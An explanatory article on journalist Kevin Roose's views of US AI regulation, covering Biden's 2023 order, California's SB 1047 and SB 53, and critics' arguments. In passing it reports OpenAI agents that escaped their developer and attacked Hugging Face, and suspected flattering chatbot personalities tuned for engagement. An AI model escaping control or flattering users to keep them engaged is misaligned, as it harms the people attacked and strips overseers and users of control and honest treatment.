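# Kevin Roose on US AI regulation, from Biden's executive order to the fight over state laws

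## Who is Kevin Roose, and which of his beliefs about AI bear on regulation?

Kevin Roose is an American technology journalist. He wrote a column for The New York Times from 2017 to 2026, and from 2022 he hosted its weekly podcast Hard Fork with Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer. In both, he commented on federal and California attempts to regulate artificial intelligence. His opinions on particular bills and orders stem from two beliefs he already held: that AI is improving faster than most institutions can absorb, and that the people who warn about its dangers deserve to be heard.

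### Career and outlets

Roose started at the Times in 2011, covering Wall Street banks for its DealBook section, as he recalled in *Leaving The Times*. He later wrote for New York magazine and hosted *Real Future*, a documentary television series about technology. Roose's Times column began in 2017, according to *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times* (Roush, 2026). His third book, *Futureproof*, gave advice on surviving the age of AI.

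Hard Fork became a show about AI more or less by accident. Roose and Newton had pitched a program on cryptocurrency and other trends of the early 2020s. The Times rejected that idea but offered them a vacant podcast feed, and they launched in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks later. In February 2023, Roose published a long, unsettling conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. In *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) recalls that the conversation drew ridicule but credits it with bringing AI safety into mainstream discussion, though this is a co-host's estimate. By Roose's count, the show later interviewed Sam Altman of OpenAI twice, Dario Amodei of Anthropic twice and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind three times.

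Accounts of when the two hosts left differ by a month. Roose announced in June 2026 that their last episode would come in August, and they retired some running segments that month. The New York Times' *Hard Fork* listing for 28 August includes "The Final HatGPT," a game built on news headlines. But Newton wrote on 17 September that the final episode was about to appear, and a later Times episode list dates the farewell, with answers to listeners' questions, to 18 September 2026. The Times continued the show in October with a guest host, Max Read, who had been one of the sharper critics of Roose's writing on AI.

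Roose and Newton launched their next podcast, Machine Gods, in October 2026, with National Public Radio (NPR) handling distribution and advertising. Flynn and Fischer (2026) report in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR for new AI show* that the two hosts own equal shares of the company behind it. Newton told them that NPR's audience among Washington policymakers was one reason for the deal. Roose's fourth book, *The AGI Chronicles*, a history of the race to build superintelligent AI, was due out on 6 October. The Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic; both facts are relevant to what listeners heard on Hard Fork.

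### The terms and the dates

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it can direct only powers the executive branch already holds, and a later president can revoke it. State legislatures pass their own laws, which bind companies that do business in the state. In California, those companies include most of the leading AI developers. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, but a president acting without Congress generally has to use other means to stop them, such as lawsuits. Much of the disputed legislation concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which companies usually train at very large cost. Lawmakers often decide which models a rule covers by setting a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in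 training above which the rule applies. They use computation as a stand-in for capability because more of it tends to produce a stronger model, and a developer can count it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

Five dates frame Roose's commentary:

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI (the Biden order).
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill on safety duties for developers of frontier models.
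- July 2025: The Senate strikes a proposed multi-year ban on state AI regulation (the moratorium) from a budget bill, and the White House publishes an AI action plan.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a narrower law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks.
- December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order directed against state AI laws.

Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes the December order as Trump's attempt to impose a rule that Congress had declined to pass. According to the same account, by March 2026 he was embracing some regulation on the issues that worried the public most.

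### What Roose believes about AI

Roose set out his view of AI most directly in "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready," a column of 14 March 2025 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system that can match or exceed people at any cognitive task. He predicted that within perhaps a couple of years AI companies would start declaring that they had built AGI, as Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, summarized the forecast a month later on Hard Fork's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a ‘Normal’ Technology? + HatGPT* (2025). CJR's *Q&A* (2025), an interview with Max Read in the Columbia Journalism Review, quotes Roose's belief that events in AI were "bigger than most people understand."

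In the column, Roose wrote that most institutions were unprepared even for the AI systems that already existed, and that no level of government had a realistic plan for the risks or the benefits. Combined with a forecast of two years or so, this is a reason to act early. A statute can take that long to draft, pass and enforce, so a legislature that waits for clear evidence of harm may end up regulating the previous generation of models. But the argument gives little guidance on which action to take, and someone who accepts it could still think a given bill is badly written.

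By the autumn of 2026, Roose and Newton were calling their outlook AI realism, which means taking AI's capabilities and risks seriously without assuming either doom or utopia (Newton and Roose 2026, *Introducing Machine Gods*). They signed the manifesto jointly, so it is as much Newton's as Roose's, but Roose had already described the approach to Flynn and Fischer: "We are not doomers," he said, and not accelerationists either.

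The manifesto places AI realism between two camps, skeptics and accelerationists. Skeptics, among whom it names the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender, start from the view that large language models have flaws that will keep them from anything like superintelligence. Accelerationists want the government to advance and spread the technology as fast as possible, and the manifesto identifies the wing of the Republican Party around the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as their loudest representatives. Roose and Newton think self-interest influences both positions. An academic who has spent a career on rival approaches to AI may be inclined to think the industry took a wrong turn, while an "oligarch" whose portfolio depends on AI companies may find any regulation that could slow them "intolerable."

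The skeptics' supposed bias concerns what the technology can do, while the investors' concerns the law, so opposition to regulation is treated as a product of financial interest. Some investors surely do reason that way. But opponents of a particular rule may also have arguments about its cost or workability, and a motive does not refute those. The manifesto also doesn't address what the leading labs might gain from regulation, though a large developer can often bear compliance costs that would put a smaller rival out of business. In their last Hard Fork episode, a month earlier, the hosts had discussed why those labs were requesting regulation and why the Trump administration was refusing.

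In their manifesto, Roose and Newton promise to take seriously the AI lab employees who had resigned that year over catastrophic risks, because people issuing such warnings "have been right about a lot of things for a long time." That record is a good reason to listen, but it is weaker evidence about a catastrophe that has no precedent, and Roose and Newton don't claim otherwise. They offer "considered uncertainty," hold that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, and say the outcome depends on choices people will make over the next few years.

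### The charge of hype

Roose's critics think he has adopted the AI industry's account of its product and so worries about the wrong things. Read made the case at length in the *CJR* interview. He argued that AGI has no agreed, measurable definition, and that talk of its "coming" suggests a single moment, like Dr. Frankenstein throwing the switch, though companies, schools and governments are already adopting AI piece by piece. He also argued that a columnist who tells readers a transformative technology is imminent helps AI companies raise capital and encourages employers who hope to cut their wage bills. "You become part of the industry when you do that," Read said. He preferred to think of language models as something like a new printing press, a powerful way to store and query human knowledge.

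Others made the same point in different ways. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites Roose's March column while arguing that consumer chatbots have been brilliant marketing for the promise of AGI. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter sympathetic to the Luddites, contributed a critique to a July 2025 segment in which the Hard Fork hosts answered their critics. He had been urging them for some time to invite more people critical of AI. In Blood in the Machine's *On AGI, mass automation, and what the Luddites really fought against*, Merchant recalls that Roose said he would do it if he could use a cattle brand on Merchant that read "FEEL THE AGI." Merchant agreed, provided he could brand Roose with "THE LUDDITES WERE RIGHT."

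The joke was friendly but didn't settle anything. Roose replied more seriously on Bluesky that nobody can be a serious critic of AI while "in denial about how useful it is." Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* objected that this is true of any subject and hardly worth saying, and that Roose was using it to bring in many larger claims about the technology. The objection has some force, because a person can find a chatbot useful every day and still doubt that it is a step toward superintelligence. Newton had gone further than Roose in a December 2024 essay he wrote alone, "The phony comforts of AI skepticism." According to Read, in *The AI backlash backlash*, the essay suggested that many skeptics were willfully ignoring how powerful AI was becoming.

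A better defense of Roose's position came up in the April 2025 interview with Narayanan. One of the hosts cited a 1940 Scientific American article, "Don't Worry, It Can't Happen," which told readers not to lose sleep over an atomic bomb. The host feared that calling AI overhyped would lull people in the same way. Narayanan put part of the blame on the hype itself, because people try a product that companies have oversold, find it disappointing, and conclude that the technology has no substance.

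Events since then have favored Roose on the speed of progress. Narayanan told Hard Fork that the world of 2027 would be "pretty much the world we're in today," with capabilities up only a little. By October 2026, Roose and Newton were describing AI programs that untangled decades-old mathematical problems in an afternoon, and a swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evidence is more mixed on Narayanan's other claim, that society would change slowly even as the models improved. The manifesto itself concedes that AI has yet to deliver the miracles its makers promised.

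The complaint that Roose focuses on the wrong harms also fits his later writing less well than his earlier writing. The manifesto lists job losses, chatbots that may hurt children, deepfakes, and data centers built with little public oversight, all of which his critics also emphasize. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) still denies that AI will exterminate humanity, but now allows that the fear may help a movement against the harm he thinks technology companies are already doing.

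### Which rules follow

Narayanan is the most useful of these opponents for questions of law because he accepts that AI will keep improving and still favors different rules. He and his co-author Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that, like electricity and the internet, it is enormously important but slow to work through an economy. They distinguish a model's capability from its power, which also depends on what people let it decide, spend or control without human approval. Even if developers raise capability quickly, society can still decline to hand over power.

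If that is right, the main place to control AI is at deployment, and the natural way to do it is use-level regulation, meaning rules on particular uses of AI. Narayanan said the law should make clear who is responsible for an accident, as it came to do with car manufacturers, and could forbid AI systems to own wealth. He also said app stores should drop apps that produce fake nude images, and social media companies should not profit from advertising them. He thought the public paid too much attention to developers compared with the businesses that use their models. He also worried that fear of superintelligence could lead to an authoritarian concentration of power, which would make the other dangers worse.

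Roose's premises tend to support model-level regulation, which applies to a developer because of how large or capable its model is. Such regulation can require safety tests before release or, much more strongly, licensing, which means getting government permission before training or releasing a model. When Narayanan described how companies with safe products could prosper, Roose cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, had cut the time and resources it gave its testers. If competition reduces testing, the market will not restore it. Narayanan agreed that this was a problem and said he had never expected markets to correct themselves, so the two were closer on the need for rules than their labels suggest.

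Roose and Narayanan disagreed about how much danger an AI model adds. Narayanan asked Roose what would happen if companies released models with no safeguards at all. Roose gave what he called the classic answer of an AI safety person, that a malicious group might use such a model to create a new pathogen. Narayanan replied that people could already strip the safeguards from openly available models, and that if this were the route to catastrophe, it would have happened by now. Newton called this "a bit glib," since the danger lies in how much easier a future model might make the task. Narayanan answered that a few extra obstacles would deter a teenager tempted by a deepfake app, but not anyone bent on mass murder. The disagreement is about who the attacker is, because safeguards are much more useful if they stop people who want to do harm but lack the skill than if the only people to fear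 are already experts.

Narayanan acknowledged that he and Kapoor had left military AI out of their scheme because they did not yet understand well enough whether armies would race to hand over control to AI. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposed another weakness. The agents that carried it out had escaped from OpenAI itself, so a rule that bound only the businesses deploying AI would not have covered them. But a rule limited to frontier models would miss a fake-nude app that runs on a small, cheap model.

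## What did Roose make of Biden's executive order?

Roose quietly approved of Biden's executive order. The day after Biden signed it, Roose (2023) wrote in *With Executive Order, White House Tries to Balance A.I.'s Potential and Peril* that it seemed to strike "a careful balance between pragmatism and caution." He made that judgment in half a sentence near the end of the Times column and used the rest to explain what the order contained and who was likely to be pleased with it.

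### Too slow or too fast

Roose began by saying that a government that regulates AI too slowly may lose the chance to prevent dangerous misuse, while one that reacts too quickly may write bad rules or stifle innovation. As an example of haste, he cited the European Union, which released its AI Act in 2021, just before a wave of generative AI tools arrived. He thought those tools made much of the draft obsolete and that the rewritten version was still "a bit awkward." Social media was his example of delay, because it had grown for more than a decade before regulators took any interest.

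Roose thought Biden was seeking a middle ground. Companies could keep developing AI largely undisturbed, under some modest rules, while the government watched them closely.

### What the order required

Biden needed an existing law to compel private companies to act. He chose the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents broad authority to make companies support national security efforts. Roose thought this could give the rules "teeth" that the industry's earlier voluntary commitments had lacked.

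The main rule applied to developers of the largest models. Roose wrote that they would have to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests before releasing a model to the public. The legal text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), differs slightly in calling for reports "on an ongoing basis," beginning when a company planned to train such a model. The company had to report how it protected the training process from attackers, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous flaws.

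Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for that testing within 270 days. Until they appeared, a company had to hand over the results of any tests it had run on particular dangers, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, or copy itself. A company that had run no such tests would have had no results to hand over. The reporting section also gave the government no power to stop a release, however bad the results.

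Roose simplified the provision on cloud computing too. He wrote that the order would require companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which rent computers to AI developers, to tell the government about their foreign customers. Biden had given the Commerce Department 90 days to propose regulations, and the reports would cover foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

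All of this is model-level regulation, or close to it, but Roose also picked out provisions aimed at particular uses of AI. Biden directed agencies to keep algorithms from worsening discrimination in housing, federal benefits and criminal justice. He also asked the Commerce Department for guidance on watermarking, which means embedding hard-to-remove information in AI-generated content to show where it came from. Roose thought watermarks could help against misinformation. Critics cited by CJR doubted that "guidance" would achieve much, since nobody could reliably tell whether an AI system had produced a given piece of content.

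### The threshold, worked through

The reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 100 septillion (10^26) operations, a figure Roose gave as an aside. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication.

OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, its best model at the time, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the training of large models, estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The threshold of 10^26 was nearly five times that. Epoch AI labels the estimate low-precision, but even if the true figure were twice as high, GPT-4 would have used less than half the computation needed to trigger the rule. CJR reported that existing models from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft already met the threshold, which seems inconsistent with these numbers.

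Roose left out two other thresholds. One, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes, was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the main threshold. It addressed the danger of engineered pathogens, which Roose later raised with Narayanan. The other applied to computing clusters, large groups of linked machines in one data center. Anyone who owned a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs are less efficient and would take longer, but the government would have known who was equipped to train a reportable model before anyone started. All three figures were defaults that the Commerce Department could revise.

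Roose expected the main threshold to catch the next generation of models from OpenAI, Google and other large companies. But Epoch AI puts Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at half the threshold and OpenAI's GPT-4o at well under half. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in the group's data to exceed the 10^26 threshold was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. The rule may still have had some effect before it was revoked, because it covered planned and ongoing training as well as finished models, and xAI was almost certainly already working on Grok-3.

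The EU's later choice of threshold complicates Roose's warning about haste. Its rewritten AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's figure, to identify models that pose "systemic risks." Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 exceeds this threshold and has counted 33 models above it. As Roose said, lawmakers had started too early to foresee ChatGPT, but they repaired the draft, and the result covered models that people were already using. California legislators stayed closer to Biden's figure when they drafted SB 1047.

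### Who would be pleased

Roose thought the order had "a little something in it for almost everyone." He expected the most worried safety advocates, including those who had signed an open letter comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons, to welcome its new requirements for makers of powerful systems. The "A.I. ethics crowd," who care more about present harms such as bias and think fears of extinction are overblown, would, he thought, like the provisions on discrimination and watermarking.

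AI companies had reasons to be content as well. Several executives seemed relieved that the order left out a proposal to require licenses for training large models, which some in the industry had called draconian. The companies could keep their current products on the market and did not have to disclose the size of their models or their training methods. They also stood to gain from easier visas for AI specialists. Roose expected people at the two extremes to be unhappy. Hard-line safety activists might want stricter limits on large models, or a block on open-source models, which anyone can download and use. The keenest boosters might resent any limits.

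Only the executives' relief came from interviews, which Roose had conducted on the day of the signing. The other reactions were his predictions, several of them worded with "may." His case for calling the order balanced rested mainly on this survey of interests, which is decent evidence that the White House had written a politically skillful document but weaker evidence that the rules would prevent harm. Roose hardly addressed whether they would, beyond saying that watermarks could help and that the Defense Production Act could make the rules enforceable.

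In the column, Roose endorsed a light form of model-level regulation that Biden had already adopted. He did not call for licensing, a lower threshold, or restrictions on open-source models. He pointed out that the order did nothing to curb the use of copyrighted work in training, but he didn't say that it should have. He also mentioned the lack of legislation from Congress without urging lawmakers to act.

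Hard Fork discussed the order on 3 November. Newton had attended the signing in the East Room and described the day to listeners. The notes for the episode, *Casey Goes to the White House* (The New York Times, 2023), describe the order as having "a little bit of everything" for people concerned about AI. That is nearly Roose's phrase, but the notes don't attribute it to either host.

### Too heavy or too weak

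Some critics thought Biden had gone much too far. James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, called the order "regulation run amok," and the former Microsoft executive Steve Sinofsky thought its purpose was to stifle innovation. Ronald Bailey (2023), a writer for the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that foreign developers, free of American rules, would overtake American companies. That would happen only if the rules slowed American companies down, and filing reports with the Commerce Department is a small burden compared with the cost of training a model five times the size of GPT-4.

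Broughel's sharper argument was that some companies might test less if they had to share their safety tests with the government. The order's wording gave this some support, at least until NIST finished its guidelines, because companies had to report only the tests they had chosen to run. This gap would also bother someone who thought the order too weak. Requiring companies to test would close it but make the rule more burdensome.

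The investor Paul Graham objected to using computing power as the trigger. He worried that it would lead the government to regulate private individuals' computing "at an exponential rate," presumably because computation keeps getting cheaper while the threshold is fixed. Epoch AI's projections partly support this. In 2025, its median forecast was about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But those models would still come from organizations with enormous budgets, and the Commerce Department had the authority to raise the threshold.

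Narayanan and Kapoor, who reviewed the order with their colleague Rishi Bommasani, were among the critics who wanted more from Biden. Newton quoted them in *Biden seeks to rein in AI*, a report on the signing in his newsletter, Platformer. They found a "glaring absence of transparency requirements" about training data, the labor behind it, and the effects of AI systems once people use them. The order sent information to the government, but they wanted much more of it made public. Roose had noticed the same omission and listed it among the things companies would like.

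Newton judged the order less favorably than Roose did. He agreed that regulation had come at the right time and that the government had learned from its neglect of social media. But he concluded that the industry was being regulated "largely on its own terms." He wrote that the order created paperwork for developers but hardly any hurdles, and let them keep building more or less as before. Roose had described much the same arrangement as a middle path. The two hosts agreed on the facts but disagreed about how much credit a rule deserves when the companies it binds are comfortable with it.

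Newton also reported a complaint from supporters of open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, accused OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind of attempting "regulatory capture" by using fear of AI to get rules that would shut out competitors. This may have been a fair criticism of the companies' lobbying, but it fits the reporting rule less well, since the threshold was nearly five times GPT-4's level, which exempted every small rival, and Biden had left open-source models on the market.

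### The foreseeable future

Roose's one testable prediction was that, without action by Congress, the order's provisions were "the clearest guardrails we're likely to get for the foreseeable future."

He was right about Congress, which passed no comprehensive AI law while the order was in force or in the year after. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, also considered Congress too polarized to produce meaningful AI legislation any time soon. The R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, a hostile analysis from a free-market think tank, likewise called a comprehensive law unlikely in the near term.

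The guardrails lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and notified Congress in *House Document 119-28*. Roose's forecast therefore holds up if it meant that Washington would produce nothing clearer in the meantime, but not if it meant that the rules would last. Newton warned in his report on the signing that the next president could "simply reverse it," but Roose gave his readers no such warning.

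Roose ended his column by asking whether AI would move faster than the White House. An election decided the fate of the reporting rule before that question was settled.

Roose had expected the revocation. On Hard Fork's *What Trump 2.0 Means for Tech + A.I. Made Me Basic* (2024), days after the November election, Newton asked him what the result meant for AI regulation. Roose said his gut reaction was that the accelerationists had won. He took Trump's promise to repeal the Biden order as a sign that the new administration would regulate AI "a lot less" than Biden had or Kamala Harris would have. He did not say in the episode whether he would miss the order.

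Newton shared the reaction but cautioned that Trump often changes his mind and might one day decide that AI had become too powerful and step in. Newton expected everyone to move very quickly for at least the first year. Trump later addressed the risks of advanced models in an order that directs agencies to assess the models' potential in cyberattack and defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

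## What did Roose say about SB 1047 and its veto?

Roose and Newton discussed SB 1047 on 4 October 2024, five days after Governor Newsom vetoed it, in the Hard Fork episode *Can California Regulate A.I.?* (2024). The episode's unsigned notes do not give Roose's opinion of the bill. They describe it as one that "would have curtailed the growth of the technology" and preview a discussion of 18 other AI bills that Newsom had signed over the previous month, to much less attention.

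The bill had probably come up on the show in August as well. The notes for the Hard Fork episode *Can Musk Get Trump Elected?*, which included a roundup of AI news, list a Times article about Silicon Valley's alarm at the bill as reading. The notes don't give either host's opinion. The October description was strong, and the bill's text shows how fair it was.

### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. Legislators passed it at the end of August, by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Lawmakers said they had learned from their failure to rein in social media, according to KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*. Roose had drawn the same lesson in his column on the Biden order.

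The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), used Biden's compute threshold of 10^26 operations and added the condition that the computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

The cost condition would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. At 10^18 operations per dollar, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $100 million and only just meet both conditions. If the price of computing halved, the same run would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, and a developer would need twice as much computation to be covered. The cost condition largely answers Paul Graham's objection to the Biden order, that a fixed threshold would eventually apply to private individuals.

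Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against intruders, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for danger and when it would order a shutdown. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the state attorney general on request.

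Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. This went further than Biden's order, which required companies to report only the tests they chose to run. If the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, the developer could not release it. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. They did not include harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

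From 2026, developers would also have had to hire outside auditors every year. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting dangerously on its own. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who used enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers from retaliation for taking safety concerns to the state, even concerns about models too small for the rest of the bill.

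The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computation used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A court could also award damages.

The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations, including changes to the compute threshold, but developers would not have needed a license or the board's permission to train or release a model.

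### Supporters and opponents

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety among the bill's backers. Wiener had made concessions on the bill. In August he told a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that he was open to Anthropic's proposal to drop a planned state agency for frontier models.

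Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said on Lawfare's podcast after the veto that SB 1047 had become "a litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community. Even so, Roose's sympathy for people who warn about AI isn't enough to establish his position on the bill.

In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), business groups objected to "unrealistic guarantees," to the shutdown requirement, and to liability "regardless of culpability." The first and last complaints don't fit the final text well, since it required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that a model was safe. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill and later appeared on Hard Fork, also thought companies misunderstood existing law. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that nothing in the common law excuses a company because a computer caused the harm. SB 1047 would have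 added a way for the state to act on an imminent threat before anyone was hurt.

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, had a better argument against the bill. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he accepted that the bill was only "a light attack on foundational elements of the digital economy." But he thought even that was a radical step that might lead to heavier attacks, and that the bill's supporters had not shown it was necessary. By this argument, someone could find every requirement in the bill tolerable and still oppose it.

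Supporters thought the bill was mild. The law professor Lawrence Lessig made that case in the Nation and accused companies that claimed to care about safety of trying to kill the bill (*Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, 2024). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just finished two years at OpenAI, also thought the bill did remarkably little (*In Support of SB 1047*).

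### Would it have curtailed the technology's growth?

The bill's text only partly supports the phrase in the Hard Fork notes. The bill did not limit the size of models, and no model in Epoch AI's data had crossed its compute threshold when Newsom vetoed it. Audits and paperwork would have cost money, but probably little compared with a training run of more than $100 million.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, summed up most of its demands as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it." That summary understates the ban on dangerous releases. The attorney general might have used a court order to keep a finished product off the market, and developers would have had to plan for that.

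Companies that publish their models' weights, as Meta did, had more reason to worry. The shutdown requirement covered only models the developer directly controlled, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) noted, so Meta would not have had to switch off copies on other people's computers. But before releasing a model, Meta would have had to take reasonable care to keep strangers from modifying it dangerously, and it could not recall the weights once they were published. A strict reading of "unreasonable risk" might therefore have ended open releases of the most powerful models while still allowing companies to sell closed ones.

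It is hard to know how strictly a court would have read the phrase. The bill required judges to consider, among other things, whether a developer's precautions were better or worse than its competitors'. A company that matched the industry's best practice would have had a good but not certain defense. It would have been fairer to say that the bill might have delayed or blocked some releases than that it would have "curtailed the growth of the technology."

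### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to the bill's use of size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as large ones. He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions, or with sensitive data. A large model would face strict standards even when it performed the most basic functions.

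Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe to regulate AI, and thought the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, and he pointed to more than a dozen bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks." The message lists deepfakes, online privacy and disruption to jobs among the risks legislators had addressed that year.

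Mowshowitz didn't believe that Newsom vetoed the bill for covering too little, since Newsom had earlier warned that it might have a chilling effect. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, blamed lobbyists and said there were good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including the need to keep barriers low for startups. Mowshowitz and Piper may both be right about Newsom's motives, but Newsom's point about small models still deserves an answer.

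The Biden order had a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data, and SB 1047 had nothing equivalent. State officials could have lowered the general compute threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million condition would have stayed. A cheap model that was good at designing pathogens would have been exempt from the main requirements, however dangerous it was. This gap is a better reason to add a rule for such models than to veto the rules for large ones.

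### Regulating the model or its uses

Newsom's complaint about basic functions is the core of the case for regulating how AI models are used. The same model can draft a birthday message or help run an electrical grid, and only the second use puts the public at risk. A small model that handles medical records may need more supervision than a huge one that answers shoppers' questions about shoes. Rules on uses can also address harms that have already occurred, and courts can look at what a person or business did without estimating what a model might do.

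Mowshowitz replied that the approach fails for the dangers SB 1047 was meant to prevent. A general-purpose model can be used for almost any task, so once it is released, the government has to rely on every user to obey the law. Terrorists and hostile governments won't, and if the weights are public, the developer can't take the model back from them. The developer is the last party able to stop such misuse before it becomes possible. This is a strong argument about mass-casualty attacks, provided the model gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

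Regulating uses of AI isn't necessarily lighter than regulating models. Ball opposed SB 1047, but he also warned that a long list of rules for particular uses could burden the whole economy. He gave the example of California's contractors, who already had to document every use of generative AI. Courts can also block rules on uses. Paul, Weiss' *Revisiting California's AI Regulatory Efforts* discusses a federal decision that blocked a California law on election deepfakes soon after Newsom signed it.

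Newsom could have signed SB 1047 along with the other bills, because they mostly dealt with different dangers. The case against signing it has to be that the bill itself would have done harm, as Ball and, in part, Newsom argued.

Roose's other remarks suggest he leaned more toward model-level regulation. He had approved of Biden's reporting requirement in 2023, and in April 2025 he asked Narayanan about competition cutting into safety testing. But SB 1047 went well beyond Biden's order, with mandatory tests, penalties and a ban on dangerous releases, so someone could support the reporting requirement without supporting the bill.

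### The narrower law of 2025

After the veto, Newsom recruited the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two other experts to help develop rules he could support. Wiener then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety standards and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It left out SB 1047's required outside audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Anthropic backed SB 53, and the headline of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* gives a fair idea of how it differed from SB 1047.

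Hard Fork covered SB 53 on 17 October 2025 in *California Regulates A.I. Companions + OpenAI Investigates Its Critics*. According to a machine-generated summary of the episode, "the hosts" called the law toothless and complained that it did not address their main concerns about AI development. The summary does not distinguish Roose's views from Newton's, so it is poor evidence of what either man thought. If both held that view, they wanted the law to require more than publication and reporting, which would be hard to guess from the show's notes on SB 1047 a year earlier.

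Much of the episode concerned laws from the same package on how AI is used. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of self-harm, share that procedure with the state's Department of Public Health, and make clear that the chatbot is not a person. The law also restricts sexually explicit images for minors. AB 621 lets victims of deepfake pornography seek up to $250,000 per violation in lawsuits against platforms that help spread it.

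The hosts also discussed Sam Altman's announcement that OpenAI would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions because it had reduced the serious mental health risks. According to the summary, they suspected the company of bringing back a more flattering personality to keep users engaged. A company can undo voluntary safeguards whenever it chooses, which is a good argument for putting some of them into law.

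### The subpoena

The guest that week was Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that had worked on SB 53 and criticized OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company. In August, a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI. It demanded all his private communications about SB 53, as he recounted in Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). He kept quiet about the subpoena until Newsom had signed SB 53, to avoid distracting from the bill, according to a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #15*.

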